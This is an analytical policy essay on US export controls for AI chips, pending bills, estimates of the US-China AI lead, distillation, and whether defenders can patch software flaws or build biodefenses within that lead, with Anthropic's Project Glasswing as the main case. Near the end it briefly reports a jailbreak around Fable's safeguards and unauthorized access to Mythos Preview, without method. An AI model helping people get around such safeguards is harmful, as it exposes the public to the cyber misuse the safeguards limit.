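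A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if a data center that already has the chips starts renting them to such firms. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license. BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that they will be diverted, but American companies are exempt. The data center rule doesn't cover recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

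The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Running at a third of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than two years to perform the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations that outside estimates give for training GPT-4, so a firm that stays under the limit can't train a frontier model in any useful time. It might still be able to run one to answer users' questions, because BIS counts computing power at a single data center or across a linked group, and a firm could perhaps rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places.

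This rule closes the gap that Anthropic complained about in May and moves policy back toward a larger lead. But Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will review applications case by case, as they do for H200s. The administration has also dropped the license requirement for exporting model parameters, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The rule is therefore best described as serving a limited lead, whose size depends on how many licenses officials grant.

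BIS's current position that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023 also has a legal weakness. BIS had previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over such services. A data center company that relied on the old advice has good reason to challenge the new position.

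### The bills in Congress

Congress has been considering three bills that would limit the administration's freedom to approve chip sales. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop an earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a scandal that month over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened support in both parties for putting stricter controls in the annual defense bill.

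The original version of the **AI OVERWATCH Act** required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, so that Congress could block individual sales by passing a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed it 42 to 2. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

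The stricter version that Eastland describes would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Such a provision could also give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

The ban would still not cover the H200, which is two generations old now that Nvidia is selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Selling China chips two generations behind is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. The bill's 18 months is how long the ban would last, while the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is how far Chinese models would lag behind, and an 18-month ban could produce a lead of three months or three years.

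The **Chip Security Act** would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor stocks of them. Researchers have proposed a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometers away. This would help catch smuggled chips, but it would not reveal who is renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but four days before Eastland's report, Nvidia said it would require firms outside the US that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips.

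The MATCH Act would restrict the machines China needs to make its own chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, whose companies include ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. If the talks fail to produce matching controls, the administration would apply American controls to those companies' products, because US law covers some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Lawmakers dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, and companies would instead need permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

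Of the three, the MATCH Act does the most to support a maximal lead. It also bears on the dispute over Huawei, because if Chinese factories can't expand, Huawei can't fill a protected market, and the main strategic reason to sell H200s disappears.

Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, agreed on December 3 to include them in the defense package. As of December 4, the final text was unpublished, and both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. The White House often seeks changes at this stage, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

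## How large is the American lead, and how much of it comes from chip controls?

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by roughly six to seven months, although the United States had between 9 and 16 times as much AI computing power. The lead is small partly because each extra month requires multiplying compute, and partly because Chinese labs learn from American models. Chip controls helped create the compute gap, but so did American spending, and the main estimates do not separate the two.

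### The lead in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure China's lag on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

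Newer tests give similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June 2026. The model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between two newer models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

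Nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so other studies compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight lag matters more for the threat from criminals, and the Chinese lag matters more for the threat from a rival state. The two lags will differ if Chinese companies keep their best models to themselves, as Alibaba has done with its larger Qwen 4.

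These figures all depend on which tests the evaluators choose. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a follower look closer to the leader than it is. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

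Percentage gaps between scores can mislead even more. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent. That figure comes from Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese one 1,464. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of the total means little. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. This is a real difference in what users like, but it is almost no evidence of who can write a dangerous exploit first.

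Epoch dates models by their public release, which causes a different error. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to publish quickly, so release dates understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to correct for this, but that figure is a personal estimate.

Estimates of the lead in months also describe the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability, from the forward-looking gap, how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. Suppose a Chinese model released in December equals an American one from June. The backward-looking gap is six months, and L, the lead time in the defensive argument, was six months for the June model's abilities. For the abilities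 of December's American models, L might be four months or a year. Defenders need the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast from chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

### The lead in compute

Estimates of the compute gap vary because they compare different things.

| Ratio, US to China | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack | One leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart |
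| 9 to 1 | Parrack | The two countries' AI compute |
| 11 to 1 | Anthropic, citing a study | Compute available to each country if the US tightens its restrictions |
| 16 to 1 | 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk | The two countries, or their top labs, including chips that Chinese labs rent abroad |
| 25 to 1 | Anthropic | Nvidia's output in 2026 and Huawei's |
| 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours | The AI computing power that each country makes |

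The bottom two rows cover chip production, and the others cover the compute companies can use. Ratios of 16 to 1 for usable compute and 50 to 1 for production can both be right, because Chinese companies use many American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Without them, China would have a third as much compute, and a gap of 16 to 1 would become 48 to 1.

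The 25-to-1 figure comes from a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It compares only two companies, so it leaves out other Chinese chip designers and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. It also adds up theoretical top speeds, which chips with slow memory rarely reach. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can move 4 trillion bytes a second to and from memory, compared with about 20 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware.

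The middle figures are harder to reconcile. The 11 to 1 ratio assumes tighter rules than those of May 2026, yet it is smaller than the 16 to 1 that other writers give for the present. The studies must be counting different chips or companies, so 9, 11 and 16 do not show a trend. The 16 to 1 estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk applies it to the top labs in each country, while 80,000 Hours applies it to the countries themselves. Parrack's ratio for a pair of labs is much lower than his national one, perhaps because more large companies share the American total. The ratio between labs matters more for who trains the next frontier model, and the national ratio matters more for how many AI systems a country could run at once.

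A lead in compute turns into a much smaller lead in time because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. The Institute for Progress estimated that 16 times the compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each adds about 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

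Under this rule, a ratio of 9 to 1 gives a lag of about 10 months, and 11 to 1 gives about 11 months. The measured lag is only six or seven months, so something else is helping the follower.

### How followers stay close

American chips are part of the answer, although the 16 to 1 ratio already includes them. Chinese firms buy some legally. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just under the export limits, and used them for AI. Other chips arrive illegally. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

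Renting chips is the largest channel. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. The rule on overseas data centers that took effect in November 2026 is meant to stop such arrangements.

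Followers also save compute because the leader has already shown what works, so they can skip most of the failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs produced similar models within months. Epoch estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

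Training material gets cheaper too. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and for practice environments, which are simulated tasks where software checks whether the model succeeded. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later, at a much lower price. ChinaTalk describes two otherwise identical labs, one of which waits and gets the same training for a tenth of the price.

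But copying methods is only a partial explanation. American labs also read Chinese papers, and researchers move in both directions. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working. Epoch AI doubts that these spillovers could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Distillation probably matters more, because it transfers the results of the most compute-intensive part of training. American developers have no stronger model to learn from, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now spend more than half of their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train directly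 on the successful solutions and skip much of the trial and error. In one experiment, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary by task. When researchers distilled R1 into smaller models, they needed at least hundreds of times less compute to reach a given score on competition mathematics, but only several times less on graduate-level science questions. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI expects distillation to cut compute by several times, though probably by less than ten times. A student model's size also limits how much it can learn. R1 scored 80 percent on a difficult high school mathematics exam, a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 73, and one about 25 times smaller scored 29.

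Some developers think policymakers overstate the importance of distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which uses the technique, argues that labs mostly use distilled data to give a model a good start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning that each lab must run for itself. Chinese labs could also hire Chinese experts to write the same training data, but they distill because it is faster and cheaper. Kyle Chan told a House committee on China in April 2026 that distillation campaigns do not fully explain Chinese labs' progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps a lot with skills a lab has not yet learned to train and less with others.

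If these writers are right, blocking distillation would make Chinese progress slower and more expensive without stopping it. The effect would probably be greatest in programming, the skill closest to hacking. ChinaTalk reports that about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges cited in Anthropic's first public accusation against Chinese labs came from MiniMax, which concentrated on coding agents, models that write and run software on their own. Code is easy to distill well because a lab can run it and keep only what works.

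### China without the help

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. It took the observed gap of six to seven months and added the time China gains from American progress. For that gain it used the Institute for Progress's 6.5-month figure for distillation, which the institute calibrated on scarce evidence such as the R1 experiments. By the rule above, 6.5 months equals two doublings of compute, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

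At a compute ratio of 16 to 1, compute alone predicts a lead of 13 months. Distillation reduces that by 6.5 months, and the remaining 6.5 is close to what tests show. At Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1, the predicted lead is 10 months, so distillation would have to explain only three or four. At his lab-to-lab ratio of 3.5 to 1, the predicted lead is about six months, and compute alone would account for the whole lag. Any estimate of how much of China's progress comes from distillation therefore depends on which compute ratio matters.

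ChinaTalk's own adjustments, by contrast, raise the unaided gap above what compute predicts. It suspects that Chinese labs gain more than 6.5 months from following American ones, because distillation is only one way to follow, and it adds two months for models that American labs keep in-house. Together these changes bring the unaided gap to more than 15 months. Either a doubling of compute is worth more than 3.25 months, or American labs also lead for other reasons. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington starts from a smaller gap and arrives at a smaller unaided one. Hindustan Times puts the lag at three to six months and quotes his estimate that it could almost double without distillation.

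As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and screen for attempts to extract it. Anthropic believes this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 percent of attempts, down from 54 percent. These changes are a partial test of ChinaTalk's view. If it is right, the lag should grow by several months over the next generation or two of models. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach as much as nine months.

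That test wouldn't show whether the new limits on renting chips or the new defenses against distillation had caused a wider gap, because the limits arrived only weeks after the defenses. The defenses may also have limited effect. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also points out that Chinese developers keep what they have already learned from each generation of American models.

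### What the controls caused

How much of the lead comes from chip controls depends on how many chips China would have bought without them, which the figures above don't show. The rule of 3.25 months per doubling gives a sense of scale. If China's compute would have doubled under free trade, the controls account for about three months of the lead. If it would have quadrupled, they account for six or seven. Both multiples are invented, and the rule leaves out what Chinese labs would have done differently with easier access to chips, such as distilling less.

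There is good evidence that the controls have some effect. Companies would not send engineers abroad with suitcases of hard drives if they could buy the same chips at home. When Malaysia, under US pressure, began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed new models because it can rent fewer advanced chips. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

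A good deal of the American lead also comes from having more money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies that small would have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. The controls constrain ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent more, since they have the money for chips and rent or seek them wherever they can.

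A shortage of Chinese talent does not seem to explain the American lead. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, measured by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin. Many of them work in the US. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. American labs can therefore use their capital both to buy chips and to hire some of the researchers a Chinese lab would need.

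The history of the gap does not show how much of the lead comes from chip controls either. The 14-month lag of early 2024 mostly reflects OpenAI's head start, because labs had trained the models behind it when the controls were new and Nvidia could still sell its modified H800 to China. The lag then shrank while Washington added rules. Opponents of the controls could take that as proof of failure, but supporters could answer that the lag would have shrunk further without the controls and that stockpiles postponed their effect. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, most of the Nvidia chips in Chinese hands were still the weaker H800s and H20s.

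### Did the controls backfire?

Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build the industry they were supposed to hold back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, from 2025, points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early that year, SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, had reportedly raised the share of usable AI chips on its production line from 20 to 40 percent in a year, while foreign toolmakers went on servicing its machines. The press had also reported the coming ban on fast memory six months before it took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. In Rhodium's reading, the US government had come to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of the controls.

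The controls cannot be the only reason China is trying to make its own chips, since Beijing's chip programs are older, but they probably added to demand for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek is now moving its software to them, but Huawei can't make enough. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's output will go from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027, which could happen without any drop in Huawei's output if Nvidia doubles its own. So far the controls seem to have raised demand for Chinese chips faster than supply.

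Critics also say that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese firms responded to the chip limits with many open models that are "good enough" and cheap to run. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* judges that Chinese labs lead the world in research on making models more efficient. But they publish much of this work, and American labs can apply it with far more chips, so it does little to close the gap at the frontier. It does help anyone with few chips, including attackers, who can run cheap open models on modest hardware.

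There is better evidence for another side effect, which is that chip controls encourage distillation, the practice that does most to offset them. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data led some Chinese labs to distill from Claude instead of building their own training systems. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned his own lab from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part because copying Claude can close the gap but is unlikely to let a lab overtake it. If Chinese labs distilled less, they might be further behind for a few years but more dangerous competitors later.

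In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of the controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. The gap could widen if American labs use their extra compute to have AI do more of their research. Epoch was much less sure about later years, since China will have had more time to learn to make its own chips.

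## Can defenses be built and deployed within the lead?

In 2026 defenders fixed some important software within the lead that American AI developers had. But most of the flaws that AI found in open-source software were still unfixed months later, and new drugs usually take several times as long to develop as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to gain. The slow part of securing software is now checking, writing and installing fixes, which more chips do little to speed up.

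### The adaptation buffer

Pilz and colleagues conclude that, because the biggest spenders tend to find dangerous abilities first, efforts to limit the harm depend on how long an ability takes to spread from those spenders to malicious or careless users. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer and prefers using it well to trying to stop the spread permanently. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She expects any lasting attempt to keep an AI ability from spreading to become just as invasive.

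Her buffer can be longer than L, the lead time, because it opens when developers can clearly foresee an ability, which may be before any model has it. If W is the number of months of warning, the timing condition becomes

D ≤ L + W,

where D is still the time it takes to build a defense and put it into use. A month of warning is worth as much as a month of lead, and a developer can get it by testing its own models carefully, without holding anyone back.

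A lead in chips may also help defenders after a rival's models have caught up. Pilz and colleagues note that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer makes them noticeably better. If finding software flaws has a similar ceiling, the leader's models will stop being better at it than the followers', but the leader can still run more copies and search more code. This helps only if searching for flaws is the defenders' bottleneck.

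### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the idea of a buffer into practice on April 7, 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview but kept the model from the public (Anthropic, 2026). The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026).

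About 50 organizations had access at first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more in June, across more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organizations whose software many others rely on, and estimates that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to use a short buffer, because fixing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it.

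Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview worked out how an attacker could exploit the flaw to set up a fake bank website that would look genuine to visitors.

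Firefox is the clearest success. Anthropic says Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. It also reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures count different things, and neither comes from an independent source, since Anthropic sells the model and Mozilla was testing it. They probably reflect a first pass through old code with a new tool, so the monthly number should fall once the backlog is gone.

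Firefox is also an easy case. Mozilla owns the code, writes the fixes and sends them to most users' browsers automatically, so D may be only a few weeks. Large companies that repair their own software are in a similar position. Anthropic's business customers used its security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it launched.

### Where the work piles up

Open-source software is harder because different people do each step. The time to protection is a sum:

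The time needed to build and deploy a defense (D) is the total time it takes to find the flaw, check it, write a fix, and have users install it.

Suppose finding flaws takes two months and the remaining steps take one, three and four months, for a total of ten. An AI model that finds flaws instantly would cut the total to eight months, and a model twice as good at finding flaws would cut it no further.

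Anthropic says progress on software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch them. Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws Claude reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers, although some maintainers ask for the raw reports. By November, Claude models had reported 37,966 possible flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report more slowly.

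Anthropic publishes a running count. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
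| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 new flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. If Anthropic had stopped reporting in November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed almost four years to patch the remaining flaws.

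The share patched is a little unfair to maintainers because it includes flaws they had only just heard about, so the early reports are a better test. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those flaws were still unpatched more than five months later. Some of those reports may have been wrong, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without an independent check. Others turned out to be duplicates, which Anthropic later removed from its totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic's patch count may also be too low.

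Maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first. By May 22 they had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones, or 14 percent, and those 75 made up most of the 97 patches. The partners found most of the 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and Anthropic has not published how many of those the partners fixed, so the 14 percent may not apply to all 10,000, although The Next Web uses it that way.

Anthropic's figure of two weeks for patching an average serious flaw seems hard to reconcile with these numbers. It probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would leave out those that take longer. Two weeks is still plausible for a flaw that gets prompt attention. Software companies then usually wait about 45 days before publishing the details, to give users time to update. That puts D at about two months, if 45 days is long enough for users to update.

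Nobody knows how often users install the fixes. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it. A released fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview make this kind of attack much faster and cheaper, so users who update slowly may be worse off for a while after a fix is released.

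Some security experts doubt Anthropic's account. Schneier (2026) complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing has been patched, that something about the data seems "fishy" and that Anthropic won't release the details. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. The security company VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public list nearly three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had claimed 88 security advisories.

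At least some of the secrecy has an innocent explanation, because Anthropic names a flaw only after users have had time to update. By November its list included flaws in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and nginx, which much of the internet runs on, and anyone could look up the public records. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, which conflicts with Schneier's claim about other models. But if Schneier is right, the buffer was shorter than Anthropic thought, because attackers could already have been using models that were just as good.

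Users can take some defensive steps before a patch is available. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, logins that need more than a password, and detailed logs that help spot intruders. These measures limit the damage from flaws nobody has found yet, and organizations could have started adopting them years before Mythos Preview existed.

### When did others catch up?

The head start ended at different times for different people. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission in April. In early June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes as a way to make Mythos's abilities widely available. Fable has safeguards against misuse, which extend the head start for as long as they hold.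 Anthropic said that testers had found no general way around them but that somebody probably would.

Anthropic wrote on June 2 that many other AI companies would probably have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The lags measured in the previous section suggest that a Chinese equivalent would arrive earlier, in August 2026 based on the four-month lag for cyber tasks, or in October or November based on the overall lag of six or seven months. These dates are projected from the lags of other models, so the true date could be later.

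A defender facing criminals should count only the shortest lag. With three ways for a dangerous ability to spread,

The lead, L, lasts until someone steals the model, another American company releases an equal one without good safeguards, or a Chinese or open-weight model matches it, whichever comes first.

Chip controls lengthen only the American lead over China. If that lead were 24 months but another American company released an equally capable model without safeguards after eight, defenders would have eight months to prepare for attacks by criminals. The longer lead would still help against the Chinese military if it wanted to keep its methods secret and so could not rely on an American company's service.

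A serious flaw with a D of two months fits easily within a four-month lead. But maintainers had still not patched some early reports after five months, which is longer than that lead, and at the 2026 pace many would remain open even after 24 months. Glasswing therefore protected the software whose owners could act quickly. For the rest, paying people to review and write patches would probably help more than a longer lead. Anthropic has moved in that direction by supporting Alpha-Omega, an open-source security program, and says it will shift its own help from finding flaws toward fixing them. Many partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches, which should cut the time to fix a flaw but not the time to install the fix.

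### Drugs, vaccines and DNA screening

Biological defenses take much longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. Even Anthropic's best case, a lead of 24 months, is less than a third of that.

Vaccine development can be much faster in an emergency. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But that work targeted a known virus, and nobody can make a vaccine against an engineered pathogen before knowing what it is. Defenders can still use a lead in AI for general preparations, and Toner suggests antivirals that work against many viruses, a universal flu vaccine and factories that can scale up quickly.

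Some of these preparations are much quicker than others. Governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders with existing methods, so D would depend mostly on how long the rules take to write and enforce. A government can buy protective equipment within a normal budget cycle. A broad antiviral still has to go through clinical trials, and if D is seven years, it will arrive five years after a two-year lead has ended.

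The buffer may have started earlier in biology than in software. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its Deep Research tool was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that defenders should already be at work. A drug that entered the approval process then would typically reach patients in 2032 or 2033, so even a good warning plus a good lead would give far too little time to develop new drugs against those threats.

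The alternative is to shorten D. Amodei asks regulators to prepare now to accept computer models of how a drug behaves in the body, and to replace some placebo patients with data from earlier patients. He argues that very effective drugs also need smaller trials. He proposes these reforms mainly to speed up cures, but thinks they may also help biodefense. If they cut seven years to three, the four years saved would be longer than the lead he hopes to get from chip controls, although nobody has tested the reforms at that scale.

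### Who gets the head start?

In 2026 one American company, and then the US government, decided which defenders got the time that advocates say a lead gives democracies. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defenses against Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks use. Around the end of May, Anthropic agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes as the first EU body to get it.

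CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the US, calls the exclusion rational and blames Europe for it, noting that putting a model with proven hacking abilities on the European market would expose its developer to strict scrutiny under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, which has its own staged-access program for defenders called Daybreak, gave the European Commission access to a new model while the EU was still pressing Anthropic to do the same, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

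On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the US and even Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Financial Express reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The National Security Agency, which handles much of the government's own cyber defense, reportedly lost access too.

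Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Engadget reports Amazon and other companies had raised the concern. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. In late June the government let around 100 American organizations that run or protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the curbs on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, a report on a Malaysian technology site, officials had also just ordered OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

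The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but that is about a sixth of a four-month lead, and it did not delay attackers who had other tools. The curbs also cut off defenders abroad whom Americans rely on. American hospitals and power companies run open-source code that people all over the world maintain, so when a maintainer in Germany loses access, American users are exposed too. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that the episode confirmed Europe's worries about depending on American AI and gave Brussels a new reason to build its own.

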